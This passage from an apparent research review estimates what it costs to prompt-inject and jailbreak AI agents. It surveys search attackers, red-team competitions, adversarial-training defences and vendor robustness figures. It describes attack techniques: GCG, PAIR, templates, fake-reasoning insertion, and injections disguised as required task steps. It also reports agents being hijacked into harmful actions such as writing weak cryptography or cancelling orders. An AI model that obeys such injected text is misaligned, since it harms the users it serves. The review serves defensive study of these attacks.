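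Human attackers did best as a group. In each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, at least one person succeeded, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, only one did better than the search attacker, breaking 75% of them. Most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 with MELON, for example, only 1% to 2% worked. A defence could therefore stop most submissions and still be broken by a crowd in every scenario.

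Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether the defences could be broken, and didn't try to measure the cost of breaking them. They say that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the way cryptography is. Such a defence could still deter attackers, since a day on a cluster could cost more than many victims are worth to an attacker. But the defences they tested cost far less than that to break. Among successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, the highest of any defence on that model.

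### Measuring risk against computing power

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure*, as OpenAI does, that defenders should aim for deterrence, and they propose measuring attacks by the computation they use. Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion FLOPs for 1,000 tokens. They add up the FLOPs used by the target, any model that writes attacks, and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

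The result is a risk-compute curve, which resembles an ASR@k curve but has average computation on the horizontal axis instead of the number of attempts. The average includes failed attacks. A convenient summary is the computation at which half the attacks have succeeded, which the researchers set to infinity if the success rate never reaches half.

One study compared three jailbreaks on small open models. The first puts the request in a ready-made template, such as a role-play. The second, PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply when added to the request. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and they still succeeded on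 94% of requests to the larger model within ten queries. An attacker can use templates instead of GCG, so the twentyfold increase offers little protection.

Safety training had similarly uneven effects. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took 43% more computation to break with PAIR and 16% more with templates. But GCG reached a 50% success rate only against the safety-trained version, so a developer who tested with PAIR alone would have missed that the model had become more vulnerable to GCG.

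The absolute costs were tiny. Running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. If renting the GPU costs $1 an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents. Even 20 times that would be far less than what most victims are worth to an attacker.

These figures don't apply to prompt injection. The study covers jailbreaks of models with at most 8 billion parameters, allows ten queries, and includes no attacks designed around a particular defence. A jailbreaker also has what they want as soon as the model answers, whereas someone who has found an injection must still deliver it. An attacker who tests injections on a commercial agent pays what the provider charges, not what the computation costs, and may also have to replace banned accounts.

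The same method can be applied to prompt injection. Researchers can compare the costs of different injections on one scale, include failed attempts, and judge a defence by the cheapest attack that still works. For agents, dollars would probably be a better scale than FLOPs because they can also cover accounts, human work and delivery.

### Errors that distort the cost

Averaging only over successful attacks understates how many queries a success takes, and can hide the effect of a defence. The medians that Nasr and colleagues report leave out scenarios in which the search failed. For GPT-5 Mini, the median rose by about a quarter, from 58 queries without a defence to 73.5 with Spotlighting, but the share of searches that failed also rose, from 25% to 53%. If every failed search used its full 800 queries, and the median is close to the mean for successful searches, the total number of queries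 per success tripled, from about 325 to about 975. Stopping failed searches earlier would reduce both totals.

Leaving out training costs has a similar effect. The reinforcement-learning attacker used 160 queries per sample, in 32 sessions of five rounds, but that count excludes the computation that updated its weights and the cost of obtaining the underlying model, a closed model without safety training that an ordinary criminal could not simply rent. These costs belong in F. They matter less if the attacker spreads them over many injections, and hardly at all to someone who gets a finished attacking model for free.

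Tests can also give the attacker feedback that someone emailing a stranger's agent would lack. Nasr and colleagues let the search attacker see each filter's confidence that it had detected an injection, and competitors watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. Tests can also give too little feedback, since a real attacker may be able to practise on an agent in their own account. A claim about an attack's cost should therefore state what the attacker could see.

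The count of successes can be wrong too. When Jain and colleagues applied a broader test for forbidden text, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152, partly because the broader test counted replies that only repeated something the attacker had supplied. That change alone would cut the cost per success by almost 30%. Automated judges can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge that is right 80% of the time gives success rates of 60% and 46% for two systems whose true rates are both 50%.

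Finally, a failed search for an attack doesn't prove that a system is safe, because the search may have been too short or the attacker too weak. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, GPT-5.4 successfully attacked Opus in 3 of 105 contests, while Opus successfully attacked another copy of itself in 15. Even the 0 wins in 36 contests are consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%.

Much larger tests have the same limitation. If the 6,000 failed emails in Irarrázaval's public challenge were independent attempts, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.05% of such emails succeed. But the email campaign in the previous section remained profitable at success rates as low as 0.002%. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 150,000 failures in a row, all from attackers as capable as those the developer hopes to deter.

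## How much does adversarial training raise the cost?

Chen, Peng and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published the training method SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization) in October 2026. In *SecPO*, they attacked their own model with a reimplementation of Nasr and colleagues' search attacker and recorded what the successful attacks cost in dollars. The large AI companies also train their models on attacks, but they don't publish their methods.

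SecPO builds on Meta-SecAlign, the defence that the search attacker beat 96% of the time. The two methods use the same kind of training examples, so comparing them shows what stronger training attacks and a better training objective each add.

### How Meta-SecAlign works

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) adds a tag called "input" for untrusted text, alongside the tags that already mark the user's turn and other messages. The agent's software puts web pages, emails and other outside text under this tag, and must stop that text from faking the end of the input message.

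To teach the model that text under the tag is never a command, the researchers take an ordinary request that comes with data and plant a second instruction in the data. For instance, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Each training example includes a good answer (the recipe) and a bad one (the history of yoga), and training makes the good answer more probable and the bad one less probable. The undefended model writes the good answer from the request without the planted question, and the bad one from the planted question alone.

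Small choices in this recipe had large effects on usefulness. The researchers' earlier method, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks with simulated tools, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 15.5% of its ordinary tasks. Planting about half of the instructions at the beginning raised that to 84.5%. Training on answers from an old OpenAI model, instead of the Llama model's own answers, brought it back down to 15.5%.

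On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of static attacks from 14.7% to 1.9% of test cases. But its training uses only simple, fixed injections. With full access to the model, GCG still succeeded in 47.1% of cases on a test of instruction following. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that succeeded on 87% of single attempts against the 8-billion-parameter version.

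### The problem with the training objective

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Write x for the clean input, x′ for the same input with an injection, g for the good answer and b for the bad one. The DPO loss for one example is

−log σ( β [ log( π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x′) ) − log( π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x′) ) ] )

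π(g | x′) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the good answer given the injected input, and π₀ is the corresponding probability for a frozen copy of the undefended model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is close to zero when the expression inside σ is large and positive, and grows as that expression becomes negative. The constant β, which Chen, Peng and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a given change in the probabilities affects the loss.

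The frozen copy is meant to preserve the model's abilities. Under certain assumptions, DPO is mathematically equivalent to rewarding good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from the copy. This penalty makes less sense for training against injections than for making a model a little more polite. The copy follows injected instructions, so the penalty applies to the inputs on which the model should behave differently.

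Chen and colleagues asked what an ideal model would do instead. On an injected input, it would answer as if the injection were absent, and on a clean input it would answer just as the undefended model does. So its answers to x′ should have the same probabilities as the undefended model's answers to x. No such ideal model exists, but the trainers planted the injection themselves and still have the clean input. They can therefore calculate the ideal probabilities by running the undefended model on the clean version. The SecPO loss makes that one substitution:

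−log σ( β [ log( π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x) ) − log( π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x) ) ] )

Suppose, for example, that the undefended model finds the bad answer e²⁰ times as probable as the good one on the injected input, and the good answer e³⁰ times as probable as the bad one on the clean input. (Ratios between whole answers can be this large because they multiply over many tokens.) Training has since made the two answers equally probable on the injected input, which is still terrible for security. Under DPO, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is only 0.13, because the model is already much better than the undefended copy. Under SecPO, the expression is 0.1 × (−30) = −3 and the loss is 3.05, so this training example changes the model's weights about eight times as strongly as under DPO.

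For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push. SecPO pushes hardest on the examples in which the injection changes the undefended model's behaviour most. On identical data, DPO reduced the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, while SecPO reduced it to about −700.

### Training against 240 attempts per example

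The second change was to replace the fixed injections with optimised ones. Chen and colleagues adapted the rewriting program PAIR for this. For each training example, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program fills eight templates, such as false claims of authority or urgency, with the instruction it wants the model to obey.
2. The model in training answers all eight injected inputs.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and suggests improvements.
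4. An attacker model uses the scores and suggestions to write eight new candidates.

After 30 rounds, or 240 trials, the program puts the highest-scoring injection into the training example, even if it never fully succeeded. The trainers then update the model on the whole batch and attack the updated version with the next batch.

The training set has 19,157 examples, so a full run makes about 4.6 million trials. Training Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that computing would cost less than $900, excluding the charge for millions of calls to the Google models that served as attacker and judge.

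The agent results come from a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which Chen and colleagues trained with less compute by reusing the injections that the program had optimised against Llama. The training took seven hours on eight H200s. This isn't strictly adversarial training, because nobody had optimised the injections against Qwen. Training Qwen on attacks optimised against it might work better.

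### What 800 attempts achieved

The main test used 80 AgentDojo cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each case, with each attempt being a complete run of the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections, as it had for Nasr and colleagues.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Cases broken | ASR@800 | Mean attempts per successful search | Mean cost | Median cost |
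|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65 of 80 | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 63 of 80 | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
| SecPO | 7 of 80 | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |

Meta-SecAlign barely lowered ASR@800, preventing the attack in only two cases, but successful searches took four times as many attempts and cost nearly seven times as much. Even so, a cost of $5.92 would deter hardly anyone. SecPO raised the cost of a successful search by another factor of six and, much more importantly, made most searches fail.

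A separate test measured how much each change contributed. It used SEP, a benchmark that plants harmless extra instructions in text a model has to process, and three attack programs that the model had not faced in training. One of them, TAP, repeatedly rewrites an attack, branching into several versions at each step.

| Attack on Qwen3.6-27B | DPO, fixed injections (Meta-SecAlign) | DPO, optimised injections | SecPO, optimised injections |
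|---|---|---|---|
| Search attacker, ASR@800 | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP, ASR@800 | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, ASR@10 | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Training on optimised injections did not stop the two search programs by itself. It helped Llama more than the other model, cutting the search attacker's ASR@800 from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 12.3%. This may be because the program optimised the injections against Llama as it trained, though the two models also differ in other ways.

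Qwen made these gains without becoming less capable. After the training, its average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 88.9% to 89.1%, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require an agent to change its plans in response to what it reads, Qwen completed 43 of 60 tasks both before and after the training, while Meta-SecAlign completed 46. In one of these tasks, the trained Qwen agent looked up the rating of a pair of shoes, found it was below the user's minimum and bought a better pair.

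### The cost per success, including failures

The dollar figures above leave out failed searches, which account for most of the cost of attacking SecPO. Chen and colleagues don't report the total, but their figures allow an estimate if every attempt against a given version costs the same on average and every failed search uses all 800 attempts.

Against SecPO, a successful search cost $34.90 for 227 attempts, or about 15.4 cents per attempt. At that rate, a failed search of 800 attempts would cost about $123. Seven successes and 73 failures would cost 7 × $34.90 + 73 × $123, or roughly $9,200, which is about $1,300 per success.

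| Version | Cost per attempt | Cost of a failed search | Total for 80 cases | Estimated cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.4 cents | $27 | $460 | $7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.4 cents | $43 | $1,110 | $18 |
| SecPO | 15.4 cents | $123 | $9,220 | $1,300 |

On this estimate, a successful attack costs about 75 times as much against SecPO as against Meta-SecAlign, and about 185 times as much as against the undefended model. If the true cost were $1,300, it would protect most individuals from an attacker targeting only them.

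This estimate is uncertain, however, because it rests on only seven successes in 80 cases. The true ASR@800 could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 17.2%, which would put the cost per success between about $600 and $3,300. The cost per attempt also comes from those seven searches alone. If failed searches cost 5.4 cents per attempt, the figure for Meta-SecAlign, the estimate would fall to about $490.

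A sensible attacker would also give up sooner. The median successful search against SecPO took 96 attempts, so four of the seven successes came within that number. Stopping every search at 96 attempts would cost at most $1,180 in total, or about $300 per success. The attacker would lose the other three successes but save nearly 90% of the money.

Attackers can lower the cost further by choosing easy targets. The $1,300 average includes spending on 73 cases where no attack succeeded. An attacker who knew in advance which seven cases were weak, and attacked only those, would pay $34.90 per success. Nobody can predict this perfectly, but attackers can learn from experience which tasks or tools are easier to exploit and target the users who rely on them.

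Cheaper attacking models may matter most. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the search attacker that uses inexpensive models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and DeepSeek and can make all 800 attempts at all 80 cases for less than $200, compared with the $9,200 estimated above. They don't report how often it succeeds against SecPO. If it broke the same seven cases, each success would cost less than $29, and if it broke only one, that success would cost less than $200. The $1,300 per success therefore reflects the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro as much as the strength of the defence.

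Some of the test's assumptions favour the attacker, so a real attack could cost more. The attacker knew the user's request and the surrounding data, and could see what the agent did after every attempt. The test also had no monitoring to detect hundreds of suspicious runs.

These figures all concern the discovery cost, F, but p matters at least as much in a mass attack. The SEP results with PISmith give a rough idea of how training changes p. An ASR@10 of 1.8% means that a single injection succeeds between 0.18% and 1.8% of the time on average, depending on whether the successes are spread out or concentrated in a few examples. In the earlier email campaign, where an agent opened one email in 50, p would be between 0.0036% and 0.036%. With a discovery cost of $1,000, the campaign would break even after between 59,000 and 1.25 million emails, up from 2,000. It would still make a profit beyond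 that point, because p remains above the 0.002% threshold. This is only an illustration, because SEP's planted instructions are harmless and a model may be more likely to resist instructions to steal.

### What still gets through

SecPO's resistance extends well beyond the attacks in its training data, which contained no agents, tools or images. On DTaP, a collection of fixed but strong attacks on agents in realistic settings, attacks succeeded in 45.9% of 1,838 cases against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. Instructions written on images never succeeded against SecPO in up to 1,600 attempts per case, but they succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

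The attacks that still work resemble the social engineering that OpenAI has described. Chen and colleagues found that many of the seven successful attacks on AgentDojo and the 140 on DTaP presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a programming environment. A file in the project stated that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran code with weak cryptography, and the agent did so. In 75 of the 140 DTaP successes, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

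Such attacks are hard to train away because useful agents often do need to act on what they read. SecPO's training data did include at least one, a published example that disguises the attacker's request as a compulsory final check. The method also assumes that the agent's software knows which text to label as untrusted, and it doesn't cover agents that must decide for themselves whether an instruction in a document is legitimate.

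The results against white-box attacks, which use the model's internal weights, are mixed. On the Llama model trained with optimised injections, switching from DPO to SecPO lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the success rate of an attack that imitates the markers between messages rose from 9.7% to 10.6%. Chen and colleagues don't aim to stop white-box attackers, but they have published the weights of their trained models, so anyone who deploys one gives attackers this access.

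The SecPO loss is also untested on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning during both training and testing. They also tried their optimised injections as training data for SecOPD, a separate training method for reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, the attack success rate on DTaP was 48.4% with SecOPD's original training set and 15.5% with theirs, so the data seems useful for reasoning models.

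### When more attacks make a worse defence

SecPO's success against unfamiliar attack programs is encouraging, but training doesn't always generalise so well. A model can learn to resist the tricks in its training data and remain vulnerable to others, in which case an attack costs only as much as the cheapest trick that still works.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. To a training set of static attacks, they added injections from RL-Hammer, an attacking model that learns by reinforcement which injections succeed. The added injections clustered on two templates. After training, the model was better at resisting attacks like those in the training set, but the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7% of 420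 cases.

The 25.7% is the undefended model's rate, so training made the model more vulnerable to this family. Training still helped overall, cutting the average success rate across five unseen families from 33.3% to 19.6% and the success rate of an adaptive search from 57.5% to 40.0%. But the trained model completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% compared with 61.9% before training. The experiment doesn't prove that the clustering caused the increase for this one family, because it compares a trained model with an untrained one rather than a narrow training set with a broad one.

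A follow-up from the same group, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that comparison. It ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the same models on 560 tasks, then trained a fresh copy of each model on each program's successful injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then tested each trained model against three attacks it had not been trained on and recorded how many cases the most successful attack broke.

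| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The other three are one or two cases each, and the two collections for Llama were almost the same size. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had also picked cases that simple attacks could already break on an unprotected model. The table is good evidence that more injections do not guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make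 it worse.

The likely explanation is that a program rewarded for every success tends to repeat a trick that works instead of finding new ones. RL-Hammer and PISmith also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a short list of strategies. Another model then scores how well the list explains a new injection, from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for a familiar one. The attacking program gets an extra reward only if the injection works. That reward is 1 minus the score, so the program gets almost no extra reward for rewording a familiar strategy.

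He and colleagues also used the score to check how much of an unseen attack family each collection covered. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. They trained three models on PIPETTE's injections and added a method that teaches the agent to check its actions against the user's request. Adaptive attackers then broke zero to four of the 40 cases on each model. These attackers had about 250 attempts per case, less than a third of the number used against SecPO.

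He and colleagues' first study suggests that rewarding variety is not enough on its own. The search attacker succeeded in 50% of cases when the model trained only on static attacks, and in 17.5% when it trained on a varied set of optimised attacks. Adding rewards for completing the user's task and for reasoning about whether each action served that task reduced this to 7.5%. But the resulting agent was more cautious than Meta-SecAlign, completing an average of 55.8% of users' tasks under six adaptive attacks, compared with 69.2%.

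The training examples have to vary in where the injection appears as well as in how it is worded. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool output left early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text the user had pasted in. An attacker who noticed such a gap could skip the expensive search and persuade the user to paste in the injection.

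## How hard is it to hijack the strongest deployed models?

Some large AI companies publish attack success rates for deployed models. These rates mean little without the attacker's budget, the safeguards in use and the surface under attack, which is the kind of work through which outside text reaches the agent. Surfaces include coding, web browsing and computer use, in which the agent looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard.

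### A public competition against 13 models

The security company Gray Swan ran the broadest comparison, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies.

In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one, the agent was checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of the attack.

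The rules mostly favoured the attackers. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to hijack.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. A successful attack therefore took about 200 attempts against Opus and 12 against Gemini. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of working attacks when the competition ended. The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and the time of participants who won nothing.

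Agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation were the easiest to hijack. Attackers succeeded on 4.8% of attempts against them, compared with 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. Some models, however, were more vulnerable in computer use. Attacks there succeeded on 16.2% of attempts against Gemini and 1.1% against Opus 4.5, compared with 0.6% when Opus 4.5 was using tools.

Gray Swan later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which produced the most worrying result about mass attacks. Attacks that had already broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half of the time. These models were harder to break, which raises the cost of finding a working injection, but the injections that worked were still fairly reliable. In the earlier email campaign, a 50% success rate against the model was enough for a comfortable profit.

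Many of the attacks also worked on other models. The sample included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

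### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red because human testers could not produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train its models on. It trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defending LLMs, which were trained at the same time. GPT-Red controls one piece of text, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. The defenders earn a reward only if they resist the attack and still complete the user's task, so they can't score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

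OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a product. It then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each model since GPT-5.3.

In a test that used a copy of Gray Swan's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios and human testers broke 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios, so its skill seems to extend beyond its training. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made. If OpenAI took the human score from the original competition, that score may be low because GPT-5.1 joined late and received fewer attempts than the other models.

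In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs, where an AI agent set the prices and handled orders. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. On the real machine, it achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

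GPT-Red could make its mistakes on the copy, where the machine's operators could not notice them. An outsider would first have to learn enough about the system to build such a copy. That work is part of the discovery cost, and it is most worthwhile when many customers use the same product.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack its coding agent, Codex, in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which was only prompted to attack, and it used fewer tokens. Specialised training can therefore make each success cheaper for an attacker, once somebody has paid for the training.

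GPT-5.6 was a much harder target than its predecessors. The Sol version failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. Indirect injections, which matter more for agents, succeeded far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. At that rate, one success against Sol took about 27 attempts on average.

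OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests for the two generations are alike, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate is about 80% lower than its predecessor's for direct injections but only about a quarter lower for indirect ones.

### Why a low average does not limit new attacks

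The 0.05% figure averages all of one attacker's attempts, so, as in the earlier imaginary tests, attacks could still succeed almost every time in a few scenarios. The figure also depends on which attacks GPT-Red tries. Another attacker may use attacks that GPT-Red rarely or never tries, and the average puts no limit on how often those succeed. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections, so the model was better prepared for this attacker than for any other.

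OpenAI's own work shows that new kinds of attack keep turning up. An early version of GPT-Red found that it could insert fake reasoning that the target model would mistake for its own. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can evidently find such attacks too, since participants in Gray Swan's competition used the same one. Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

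The same model can fail more often when the attacks are stronger. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks, where a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The earlier formula for independent attempts would predict 99% for a hundred.

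Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, shows the effect of a better attacker by comparing two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts per scenario. The models had reasoning switched on. The "probes" in the table are monitors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

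| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Newer attacker, no probes | Newer attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% of attempts (31 of 40 scenarios) | 2.1% (18) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 2.4% (20) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.1% (5) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

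Without probes, the newer attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 about 65 times as often as the older one in the same scenarios. Opus 5 was more robust than both Fable models against the older attacker but less robust than both against the newer one. A developer who tested with only the older attacker would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to deploy.

Even Fable 5.1 with probes failed to stop the newer attacker in about one of every eight attempts. If each attempt cost 15 cents, as estimated for the attacks on SecPO, a success would cost little more than a dollar. But that excludes the cost of training Shade. Gray Swan also trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. Anthropic calls the evaluation a stress test with highly permissive conditions.

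### A safeguard that made hijacking easier

Fable 5.1's coding results also show a weakness caused by a different safeguard. A classifier flags requests that could help with hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the newer attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

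The figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the newer attacker's injections worked once they reached Opus 4.8, compared with about one in ten of the older attacker's. They don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same injections, because the classifier may have sent Opus 4.8 the most effective ones. For now, though, someone attacking a coding agent built on Fable 5.1 will often face an older, weaker model, and may learn to trigger the switch on purpose. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

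### Computer use and browsing

In February 2026, coding appeared safer than computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In computer use with reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

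Seven months later, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better in computer use. Shade made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and succeeded once in each of two scenarios. Fable 5 had failed in six of the 14 scenarios and Opus 5 in one. The attacker and scenarios may have changed since February, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is so large that changes in the test probably don't explain all of it. At 15 cents per attempt and 1,400 attempts per success, each success would cost about $210, and probably more, because processing screenshots is expensive. Turning on the probes did not change Fable 5.1's result.

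Browser results have also improved, though frequent changes to the test make the trend harder to follow. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, compares two models on the same 148 browser environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.4% of the environments and against the later Claude Mythos Preview in only one. With safeguards, they succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 7.4% and against Mythos Preview in none.

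By May, Anthropic was using a set of 129 environments. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The same table gives 5.9% for Mythos Preview without safeguards. If each environment got equally many attempts, attacks must have succeeded at least once in 5.9% or more of the environments, so Mythos Preview did much worse here than when it failed in one environment out of 148. It did worse because the attacks were different, not because the model had become weaker.

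In the summer, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser environments, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. In September, Anthropic tested the models inside its Claude Cowork product, with 10 attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 2.6% against Fable 5.1. With the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attempts succeeded against either model.

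This is the best result on any surface, but the test was easier for the defenders than the Shade tests. Professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. If the attempts were independent, no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.3%, but only for attacks like these. An attacker who could refine injections against the safeguards themselves might succeed more often.

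### How the developers compare

Developers' own tests use different attacks and scenarios, so their scores can't be put in one ranking. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because it runs the same attacks on models from several companies. The version in Anthropic's September card uses 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. It excludes models that participants had attacked directly.

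| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not stated | not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | not stated | not stated | 24% to 53% |

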